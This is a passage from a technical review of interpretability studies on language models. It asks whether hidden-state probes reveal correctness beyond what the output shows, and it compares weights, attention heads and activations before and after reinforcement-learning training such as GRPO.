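Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the reasoning once an intermediate answer scored high enough. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy, and they conclude that the models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. The result is better evidence of unused information than a probe score alone, because it shows that acting on the signal can shorten the reasoning. But an outcome-only reward gives no credit for stopping early, so a model loses no reward by spending extra tokens checking a correct answer. A rule based on the visible text might also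 have worked as well as the probe, for example by stopping when the same answer kept recurring.

Turning a warning into a correct answer is harder. In *What Am I Missing?* by Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), a "student" model pauses during a math problem and writes a question about its own reasoning, a "teacher" model answers it, and the student rewrites the step. The study used three Qwen3 models and Olmo-3-7B-Think, and in most runs the same model was both student and teacher. Before the teacher replied, a small probe used the student's last-layer hidden states from before and after the question to predict how often the student would reach the right answer.

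The paper gives two sets of Brier scores for this probe. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The main text reports 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. An appendix reports 0.195 to 0.209 for the three Qwen3 models and 0.177 for Olmo, with rank correlations between prediction and correctness of only 0.21 to 0.33. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Always predicting the overall success rate $p$ would score $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 if the model succeeds 80% of the time. Unless that rate is known, even the better scores don't establish that the probe distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

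Luo and colleagues used the probe and a process reward model to choose when the student should ask a question. The student was wrong in 51.4% of the selected cases, so the combination did find weak reasoning. But asking questions reduced accuracy by 13.8 percentage points where all five of the student's original samples had been correct. It raised accuracy by 19.3 points where all five had agreed on a wrong answer, although there were only 28 such cases. The net gain across all the selected cases was 0.22%.

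### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can score well by recognizing hard questions, without distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Suppose a model solves half of its questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the probe detects only which half a question belongs to. Then 90% of the correct rollouts come from easy questions, and 90% of the incorrect ones come from hard questions. A random correct rollout gets a higher score than a random incorrect one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With probability 0.18, both come from the same half and tie, which counts as half a success. The AUROC is

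$$0.81 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.18) = 0.90$$

That is higher than Di Cicco's 0.881. With one attempt per task, that study can't separate the two abilities.

GRPO needs the ability that this probe lacks, because it compares rollouts of the same prompt. Suppose developers add a difficulty score $d$ to every reward in a group. The mean rises by $d$ and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantage doesn't change:

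$$\frac{(r_i + d) - (\text{mean}(r) + d)}{\text{std}(r)} = A_i$$

A probe at the end of the prompt can't distinguish between the rollouts in a group, because they all share the hidden state at that position and so get the same score. To tell them apart, the probe has to use hidden states from after the rollouts diverge.

A good estimate of difficulty could still help training by serving as a baseline, as the value probe does in the training method POISE, or by helping developers choose prompts on which the rollouts will disagree. But a training algorithm needs a signal that varies within the group, such as the distance signal in the method SHEAR, to favor one rollout over another or one part of a rollout over the rest.

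Two studies suggest that difficulty accounts for much of what probes find. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) predicted each of three models' accuracy on different kinds of visual task from its own hidden states and, as a control, from those of the other two. If a probe detects a model's particular weaknesses, the model's own states should predict its accuracy better than the other models' states do. On 31 kinds of task, the probes found nothing particular to the model. When the images varied instead, one model's own states predicted its weaknesses with a partial correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for the other models' states. The data were sparse, so the probes may have missed a small advantage for a model's own states.

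*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of hidden states with simple predictors of correctness based on the prompt, including the question's category. Small models answered 62.2% of questions correctly in the easiest category and 19.5% in the hardest. Hidden states improved the prediction by only 2.4 percentage points over the best simple predictor. Within single categories, the difference was 3.0 points in one and −2.5 in another, both within the noise. The paper notes that a model need not represent correctness, which is a relation between an answer and the world. Hidden states must encode a refusal somewhere, however, because refusing is the model's own decision.

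### Forty-eight tokens into the reasoning

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether difficulty or visible text could explain the same probe's results. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning that it runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It answered synthetic logic questions that list some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A program determined the correct answers. The linear probe read hidden states from layers 24, 36 and 47 on all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response.

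The test included only responses that had not yet stated an answer. An earlier version used all the text before the line that announces the final answer. But in 56% of the responses that Kirin later checked, the model had already written the correct conclusion before that line, so a probe there may be checking a finished answer instead of predicting one.

On 599 questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, meaning the average and lowest log-probabilities of the 48 tokens, gave 0.515. Kirin also compared the probe with several classifiers given the same visible text. The simplest used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word frequencies, and the others were language models fine-tuned to predict correctness. Another 1,164 questions, all requiring longer proofs, provided a stricter test of difficulty.

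| Test | Probe | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599 questions, across questions | 0.758 | Token confidence | 0.515 |
| 599 questions, across questions | 0.758 | TF-IDF | 0.641 |
| 599 questions, across questions | 0.758 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 |
| 599 questions, across questions | 0.758 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| 599 questions, across questions | 0.758 | Proof length and prompt length | 0.686 |
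| 1,164 questions, across questions | 0.683 | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| 1,164 questions, within a question | 0.74 | Token confidence and question features | 0.52 |
| 1,164 questions, within a question | 0.74 | TF-IDF | 0.75 |
| 1,164 questions, within a question | 0.74 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.72 |

The probe's large lead over token confidence mostly disappears against stronger alternatives. DeBERTa matched the probe using only the text, although its score on the 599 questions fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled each response by its first final answer instead of its last. On the longer proofs, six facts about the question plus token confidence predicted success as well as the hidden states did. Combining them all raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

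The within-question rows compare a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the result. The probe ranked the correct response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with a confidence interval of 64% to 83%. This signal could guide GRPO, but it is also available from word frequencies in the text and may not concern the quality of the reasoning. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect response usually stated its answer sooner. The probe picked the correct response in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the rest, so it may have detected that a response was about to commit to an answer early. Rewarding this signal could favor responses that answer later, whether or not they are right.

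The result also didn't carry over to GSM8K. There the probe ranked the correct response higher in 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

Kirin also tried to use these readings. Letting the model abstain when a probe predicted failure raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on the 70% of questions it still answered. But once several responses to a question were finished, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond how much those responses agreed. Attempts to improve the answers failed, including pushing the hidden states along directions derived from probes and giving extra loops to questions that the probe marked as hard.

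A separate experiment in the same paper, more informative about depth, used a probe to pick the best of several candidate answers. Random choice would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, which was as good as the last layers on the final loop. Each loop runs 48 layers, so layer 8 on the third loop is the 104th of 192 layer applications, and the information that a linear probe can use is already available a little past the middle of the computation.

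### When later layers suppress the right answer

The hidden states can also contain the answer even when the model fails to give it. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied this in models counting letters. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model has to produce the count as its next token. The model writes no reasoning first, so everything happens within the layers at one position.

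The study covered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. On 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were evenly split among one, two and three, the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models mostly repeated a single count, typically 1. Yet linear probes found information about the letters in early and middle layers. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could not have memorized the counts.

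To find where the count was lost, Datta and colleagues combined the logit lens with activation patching. They copied activations from a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" into a second prompt with "ada" in place of "apple". If a component helps produce the right count, copying its activation should move the output toward the first prompt's answer. Copying activations from some components moved the output away from that answer, mainly the MLPs in the last two layers and, in some cases, attention in the last layer.

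This goes beyond a probe score because it identifies components that act against the right answer. However, the patching experiments used only prompt pairs in which the model favored the right count on the original prompt. They show that late layers can work against the right answer even when the model still favors it, but not why the model favors a wrong answer on other prompts. The evidence for those prompts depends more on the logit lens, which relies on the assumption that earlier layers use the output's format.

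Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned models showed the pattern, so rewards on final answers didn't create it. A reward for the right count would favor weakening the suppression, but only if the model sometimes samples that count. A group of eight rollouts provides no gradient from the reward when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. That would happen in only about 4% of groups if the model sampled the right count a third of the time, but in 85% if it did so 2% of the time. The information could therefore stay suppressed for a long time in a model that nearly always answers "1".

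### Do models know more than they say?

The letter-counting study argues that some knowledge never reaches the output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly that a model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than its output uses. They took five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and showed each one a question followed by a possible answer. For each of 50 questions, they recorded the hidden state after the correct answer and subtracted the average state after the incorrect ones. They averaged these differences to get a direction. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose hidden state pointed furthest along that direction.

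The best layers were 56% to 70% of the way through the networks, so the results are evidence about intermediate layers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the method raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.7% to 80.4%. The paper suggests that the models represent the right answers but fail to route that information to the output.

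Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as the output. The 48% comes from scoring each candidate separately, by the average log-probability of its tokens after the question. This method favors common phrasing and doesn't let the model compare the options. The model might do much better if it saw them as a lettered list and chose a letter. Liu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model scored 69.3% on MMLU, where it picked from multiple-choice options in subjects including some at college level. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that 48% understates what the model can express. A direction that beats 48% may therefore not beat the model's answers when it is asked in a better way.

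The gains on TruthfulQA are much larger and need a different explanation. They depended on learning the direction from TruthfulQA itself. In the three smaller models, a direction learned from ARC-Challenge improved accuracy by only 5 to 13 percentage points, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 38 to 45. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. But a direction learned from 50 examples might also reflect how this dataset phrases its true answers, for instance if they are more cautious than the false ones. Testing a classifier given only the text of the answers could distinguish between these explanations.

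The direction failed when the models had to write their own answers. Using it to choose among five generated answers to TriviaQA questions changed accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%, while always making the best choice would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the generated answers being longer and more varied than those used to define the direction. They may be right, but the failure is still relevant to RLVR because it also trains on generated responses.

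Other studies compared probes with the output more strictly, and the probes' advantage usually shrank. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models generate answers normally, ten features of the visible answer match or beat hidden-state probes. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined hidden states with information from the output. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the output-based predictor was already close to perfect, this increased AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, which left more room for improvement, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060.

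It is also unclear what the remaining signal represents. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The hidden states for one type of false answer largely overlapped with those for factual answers, and standard detectors failed on it. Another type formed a distinct cluster that was easy to detect. If they are right, a probe will do worst on errors that come from confidently recalling something false.

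Defenders of hidden knowledge have good replies. Carmichael found that about 40% of the signal remained and could not be recovered by reading the output. A match between a text reader and a probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, since the reader may be a capable model with its own training. A linear probe may find nothing because it has too little data or tests for the wrong kind of pattern.

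In some cases, probes of hidden states were more accurate than the model's own output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. The proposed positions contained no clue to which were right. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow without writing out the steps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the study found no concealed knowledge. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states to estimate economic statistics for places and companies. With a few dozen labeled examples, the linear models were often more accurate than the figures the model wrote, especially for less common statistics. A version that used no labels for the statistic in question also beat the written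 figures, which suggests that the advantage didn't come only from the labels teaching the linear models something new.

On balance, this evidence suggests that hidden states usually contain little information about whether an answer is right beyond what the output gives, when researchers prompt the model well and read the output carefully. The exceptions tend to involve partial computation, as in the ant task and perhaps letter counting, or quantities that the model does not express well in words. These exceptions may still matter for training, because even a small advantage over the output is useful if it is reliable and varies between rollouts of the same prompt. Most of these studies did not test for that.

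### What the probes show about reinforcement learning

Almost none of these studies can show what reinforcement learning did to the hidden states, because they probed models at a single stage of training. Zhang and colleagues found that correctness was much easier to read in R1-Distill-Llama-8B than in the related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the distilled model learned long reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, so the difference was not caused by reinforcement learning on that model. QwQ-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, but its probe score doesn't show what changed without a score from the same model before that training. Datta and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which differ by a whole post-training recipe.

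Only Kirin probed the same model before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. Ouro-RLTT is a further-trained version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, and both answered the same 1,164 logic questions. In pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher 57% of the time before the training and 72% after it. The confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 27 percentage points.

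The training may not have caused this result. Before training, the model gave a final answer in only 47% of its responses, so there were fewer pairs to compare, and they came from different questions than the pairs after training. At the point where the probe read the model's text, the model was often still adding invented options to the question's list instead of reasoning. RLTT is also an unusual form of reinforcement learning that rewards the trajectory of hidden states across loops, so the result wouldn't isolate the effect of an outcome-only reward even if the two sets of responses were comparable.

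In the task of choosing among supplied answers, every version of the model receives the same text, which avoids the problem of different responses. Probes trained on Ouro-RLTT and tested on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and the original pretrained model had accuracy within 0.028 of probes trained directly on those models. The direction the probes use was largely in place before reinforcement learning began, although training can move such a direction.

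## Before-and-after comparisons of weights and hidden states

The most direct way to find out what reinforcement learning changed in a model is to compare the model before and after training. Researchers have compared individual weights, attention heads, and the hidden states that both versions produce for the same text. These comparisons examine the model's intermediate layers rather than the intermediate steps of its reasoning. Most of the hidden-state studies measure the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

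### Which weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the published weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

The smallest changes, to about 5% of the weights, came from DPO and KTO, which learn from a fixed set of judged responses. The two GRPO models changed more, with 14.0% of the weights changing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 31.5% in DeepSeekMath 7B. The 5% figure therefore doesn't apply to training on answers that a program checks.

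Nearly every weight matrix in every layer changed by a similar share. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, which rescale hidden states and hardly changed. This breakdown covers only one DPO model and one model trained with PRIME, a method that also scores intermediate steps, so it doesn't establish that an outcome-only reward would spread changes as evenly.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small changes mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, which requires little change to the weights. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct responses left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. The drift penalty made little difference, since a GRPO run left 69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. Tokens that the model already assigns high probability produce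 small gradients, which is consistent with their explanation.

Numerical precision also affects which weights appear to change. These models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of around 0.000001, and the Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by no more than about that much per update. At that rate, a weight near 0.02 would need about 60 updates in the same direction before its stored value changed, while one near 0.002 would need only about 8 because the stored values are closer together there.

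Rounding could explain several details of the results. Layer-normalization weights are often much larger than matrix weights, and a weight near 1 would need thousands of such updates to change. Supervised fine-tuning usually runs at a higher learning rate, so its updates reach the threshold sooner. Rounding would also make different runs change many of the same weights, since small weights change most easily in every run. In two runs with different random seeds, 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% for randomly chosen weights. Mukherjee and colleagues see the overlap as a sign of a partly transferable subnetwork. A stricter baseline would choose random weights similar in size to those that changed.

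But rounding can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, updates in the same direction could have moved a weight by 0.008, far past the threshold, yet 86% of the weights kept their stored values. Most updates must have been much smaller than the maximum or have canceled out. Whatever the cause, the released model computes with the stored values, so its new behavior must come from the weights that did change, apart from any effect of differences below 0.00001, which the study ignored.

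The changes to each matrix were also nearly full-rank, at 99.4% of the maximum for DeepSeekMath. A low-rank change would combine only a few patterns across the whole matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes few weights but can still affect almost every direction. Rank is a fragile measure, however. Suppose that training changes four weights by the amounts on the left, and that storage rounds each amount to the nearest whole unit:

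$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix has rank one, because its second row is 0.6 times its first. The right one has rank two, and one of its weights appears unchanged. A dense, low-rank change can therefore look sparse and full-rank after rounding. Measuring how much of the total change lies along its few largest directions would be more informative.

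Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the weights that had changed would be enough to produce the same gain. They repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run while freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. The restricted PRIME model scored 72.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 69.8% for the ordinary one. On the DPO tasks, the restricted model averaged 41.9% and the ordinary one 40.3%. The restricted and ordinary runs agreed on 90.5% of the final weights for PRIME and 94.0% for DPO, but much of this agreement is by design, since the frozen weights are the same in both. The experiment shows that training this subset can produce the full gain, but leaves open whether a different subset would have worked too.

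### Attention heads under two kinds of training

Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different earlier tokens. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked which heads mattered to the output during training. They paired a normal text with an altered one and estimated how much the output would change if a component's activation on the normal text were replaced with its activation on the altered one. The connections with the largest estimated effects formed a circuit. They called a head emergent if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the original model's.

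Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and built a new circuit every 100 steps. Supervised fine-tuning added many attention heads to the circuit, mostly in middle to late layers. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. GRPO added few heads, which came and went, and their number rose and fell with the accuracy reward. They interpret the GRPO pattern as a search in which training tries out heads and keeps the useful ones.

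The pattern was different in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Heads again accumulated during supervised fine-tuning, but in early to middle layers. GRPO also activated many heads in those layers after step 500. Park and colleagues hypothesize that because Llama was weaker at mathematics, training had to improve a broader set of skills.

An emergent head can enter the circuit with its own weights unchanged if earlier layers send it different hidden states or later layers use its output differently. The cutoff also adds noise, because a tiny change can remove or restore a head whose score is close to it. This may explain some of the fluctuation under GRPO. Some of the differences between the original and trained models' circuits may also reflect the style of the text, because each model's normal text was in its own style of answer and its altered text was in the other's.

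Disabling heads gave mixed results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, switching off emergent heads reduced accuracy on AMC from 66.2% to 59.0%. Switching off heads found only in the original model's circuit reduced it more, to 53.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off emergent heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. Park and colleagues also took the heads that emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and halved their activity in the original model. AIME accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but MATH accuracy rose from 56% to 63%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. These heads influence the output, but the tests don't show that their emergence made the trained model better.

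### Drift that grows toward the output

A sparse autoencoder expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few features, many of them interpretable, from a large learned dictionary. Autoencoders trained on different checkpoints learn different dictionaries, which makes their features hard to compare. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this problem by training one autoencoder per layer on hidden states pooled from all checkpoints, then keeping it fixed.

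They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and compared 13 checkpoints. The main autoencoder described each hidden state with 32 of its 12,288 features. If $\bar{a}_f(t)$ is the average activation of feature $f$ at step $t$, measured at the last prompt token, the feature's drift is

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(600) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the top of this 28-layer model. The method rescales activations by their typical size before encoding them, so the larger hidden states of late layers don't explain the increase. The drift was gradual across checkpoints, but about 86% of the strengthening of features happened early, by step 50.

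At layer 27, only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. The ones that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, or to connecting phrases. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Du and colleagues found similar formatting features among those that strengthened most. They conclude that short training mainly changes how a model lays out its reasoning, not how it represents the problem.

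The ordering of the layers is more reliable than the size of the drift. In another table in the paper, one feature drifts by 0.81 in a second GRPO run and by 0.47 in a third. These values are hard to reconcile with a maximum of 0.060, and the paper does not explain the difference. The autoencoder also leaves slightly more than half of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, and a change in that half would not appear in any feature.

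Two other studies also found large changes near the output. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gave 400 prompts to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and to a public model that someone else had trained with GRPO. For each prompt, Nabi measured one minus the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at the last prompt token. The average rose from 0.013 at layer 1 to 0.511 at layer 28, the last, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. But if the public model started from a different version of Qwen3, such as the instruction-tuned one, these values include the differences between those versions as well as the effect of GRPO.

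In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measured the region that a concept occupies among the hidden states. They collected examples of a concept, such as a unit of time, and computed its axis, the average direction of its hidden states. The concept's span is the largest cosine distance between the axis and any of those states. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 GSM8K problems, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 51.2% to 53.6%.

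The comparison covered 18 concepts at five layers, and most of the 90 combinations barely changed. The clearest change was for "minute" at layer 27, where the span shrank from 0.711 to 0.594. The angle between the axis and the most distant example fell from about 73 degrees to about 66. Because the span depends on that single example, one unusual sentence could produce much of this change.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization to train the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to answer questions about images. They trained only small matrices added to the model. The axes of visual concepts turned almost only at the last layer, by about 13 degrees (a cosine distance of about 0.026).

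The paper contrasts these local changes with the training of CLIP, a model that links images and text. During that training, concept axes turned at every depth the researchers examined. But they trained CLIP from random weights, so it had no concepts to begin with, and the contrast doesn't show that reinforcement learning changes concepts less than supervised fine-tuning would.

### Reorganization in the middle layers

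Other measurements suggest that the middle layers change most. Nabi used 200 mathematics problems to represent reasoning and 200 trivia questions to represent factual recall. At each layer, the difference between the two groups' average hidden states gives a direction that separates them. The cosine between this direction before and after GRPO averaged 0.453 across layers. It was high in the first layers, fell to 0.173 near layer 15, and partly recovered in later layers. Directions from separately trained probes showed a similar pattern.

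New probes still separated the two groups perfectly after training, with an AUROC of 1.00. Nabi concludes that GRPO kept the information but changed where the hidden states hold it. Word frequencies alone separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.991, which weakens the result as evidence about reasoning. The direction may largely distinguish mathematical vocabulary from trivia vocabulary.

When a direction turns, the old one may still be usable. In this model's 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.453 means the old direction still captures 45% of the new gap between the two groups' averages, and at the lowest point it captures 17%. Whether that is enough to separate the groups depends on how widely each one is spread. Kirin's probes for choosing among supplied answers transferred between versions of a model with little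 loss of accuracy, so an old probe can remain useful after a direction moves.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train small models to choose moves in Tic-Tac-Toe, where every position can be enumerated. They gave a reward for the move and further rewards for legality and format. The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, chose a best move 73% of the time when the prompt described the board in words and 44% of the time when the prompt drew it in text characters.

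Nagar and Tan passed the model's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary web text, then mapped them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighboring points together. They used an F-statistic to measure how well boards with different properties separated along the map's main axis. At layer 12, the statistic fell from 5,285 to 316 for whose turn it was and rose from 274 to 2,330 for how far the game had progressed. Strategic situations, such as having to block an opponent, stayed poorly separated, with the statistic rising only from 82 to 194.

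Nagar and Tan report that the middle layers, around layer 12, reorganized most, while early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. However, t-SNE maps are a weak basis for comparing amounts of change because t-SNE stretches and compresses distances. A property can also dominate one map and not another even when both sets of hidden states encode it equally well.

Probes on the original hidden states suggest that GRPO made some information more prominent without making any of the tested information easier to recover. Before training, probes could already read whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the board was legal, all with an AUROC of 1.00, and training did not change these scores. The scores for strategic situation and board symmetry, which had room to improve, moved by 0.005 or less.

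In one case, probes perfectly separated legal boards from boards that can't occur in a game, but the model didn't use this information and responded to the impossible boards with ordinary moves. Training had never included such boards, so the reward had never favored responding to them differently.

### Strongly active channels and the rest

Both the late-layer and the middle-layer results depend on which coordinates of the hidden state have the most influence. In many language models, a few coordinates have much larger activations than the others, a property called anisotropy. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) refer to coordinates as channels. At each layer, they selected the channels whose average activation was unusually far from zero, about 5% of the total in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

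The pretrained model relies heavily on these channels to predict ordinary text. Setting them to zero raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 8.84 to 3.9 million, while setting the same number of other channels to zero raised it only to 31.

Jha and colleagues then trained the same pretrained model separately with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. If $C$ is the set of strongly active channels at a layer before training and $C'$ is the set after it, their measure of change is

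$$D = \sqrt{|C \,\triangle\, C'|}$$

where $C \,\triangle\, C'$ contains the channels that belong to only one of the two sets. Supervised fine-tuning changed the membership more than GRPO did. This is one of the few comparisons in which both kinds of training began from the same weights, but the measure records only which channels cross a threshold. A channel can change a great deal without crossing it.

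A separate experiment started GRPO from the supervised fine-tuned model. This time, Jha and colleagues kept the original grouping fixed and measured how far the activations moved on identical text, as a percentage of their original size. By this measure, the less active channels changed more than the strongly active ones, but they didn't necessarily move farther. For example, if the strongly active group has an initial length of 100 and moves by 2, it changes by 2%, while a less active group with an initial length of 10 that moves by 1 changes by 10%, despite moving half as far.

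The distinction also affects how to read Nabi's figures. A few very large channels can dominate the cosine between two whole hidden states. If those channels are equally large in two groups, they contribute nothing to the direction that separates the groups.

### Why the studies point to different layers

The studies used different models, tasks and measures:

| Study | Model | Task or text | Training | What it measured | Where the change appeared |
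|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Ten models | Several | Seven algorithms, including GRPO | Share of weights that changed | Similar at all depths in the two models shown |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | Supervised fine-tuning | Heads new to the circuit | Mostly middle to late layers |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | GRPO | Heads new to the circuit | Few heads, varying during training |
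| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mathematics | Both, separately | Heads new to the circuit | Early to middle layers |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Mathematics | GRPO | Largest change in a feature's average | Layer 27 (0.060) |
| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics and trivia prompts | GRPO | Cosine between old and new separating directions | Near layer 15 (lowest, 0.173) |
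| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B | Mathematics and trivia prompts | GRPO | Cosine distance between hidden states | Layer 28 (0.511) |
| Nagar and Tan | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Tic-Tac-Toe | GRPO | Separation of boards on a map | Around layer 12 |
| Jha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | GRPO after supervised fine-tuning | Relative change in activations | Less active channels |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | GRPO | Span of a concept | Layer 27 (0.711 to 0.594) |
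| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | Questions about images | Proximal Policy Optimization | Rotation of a concept's axis | Last layer (0.026) |

One reason for the late-layer results is that the residual stream accumulates changes. For the same input token, let $\Delta h_\ell$ be the difference between the new and old hidden states at layer $\ell$, and let $\Delta F_\ell$ be the difference in what that layer adds. Then

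$$\Delta h_\ell = \Delta h_{\ell-1} + \Delta F_\ell$$

The difference at layer 27 is the sum of the differences introduced by layers 1 to 27, plus any change in the original token vector. If every layer changed its addition by the same amount and in the same direction, the total at layer 27 would be 4.5 times the total at layer 6. If the changes were equal in size but at right angles to one another, it would be $\sqrt{27/6}$, or about 2.1 times. Weight changes spread evenly across layers, as Mukherjee and colleagues describe, could therefore produce hidden-state drift that grows with depth.

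Equal changes across layers don't fully explain Du and colleagues' figures, however. The drift they measured grew by a factor of 4.6 between layers 6 and 27, but almost all of the growth came after layer 20. Either the late layers changed more in what they add to the hidden state, or they amplified small differences from earlier layers.

The equation can't distinguish these possibilities, because $\Delta F_\ell$ depends on changes in a layer's input as well as its weights. A layer with the same weights will add something different if its input is different. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the old and new versions of a layer the same input. Experiments that freeze some layers during training address the related question of which layers have to change.

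If training leaves the unembedding and the rescaling before it unchanged, it can change the output only by changing the last layer's hidden state. It doesn't have to change the hidden state at any particular middle layer, since it can alter the layers above that one instead.

A second reason is that the direction separating two groups can turn while the hidden states hardly move, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the average hidden state is $(10, 1, 0)$ for mathematics prompts and $(10, -1, 0)$ for trivia prompts. The direction that separates them lies along the second coordinate. The following changes have opposite effects:

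| Hidden states after training | Cosine between old and new directions | Cosine distance between old and new hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| $(10, 0, 1)$ and $(10, 0, -1)$ | 0 | 0.01 |
| $(10, 1, 10)$ and $(10, -1, 10)$ | 1 | 0.29 |

In the first row, the separating direction turns by 90 degrees, but the states barely move because their large first coordinate stays the same. In the second row, both groups move a long way together, and the separating direction does not change. Nabi's two results are therefore compatible, even though the turn is greatest near layer 15 and the overall drift is greatest at layer 28.

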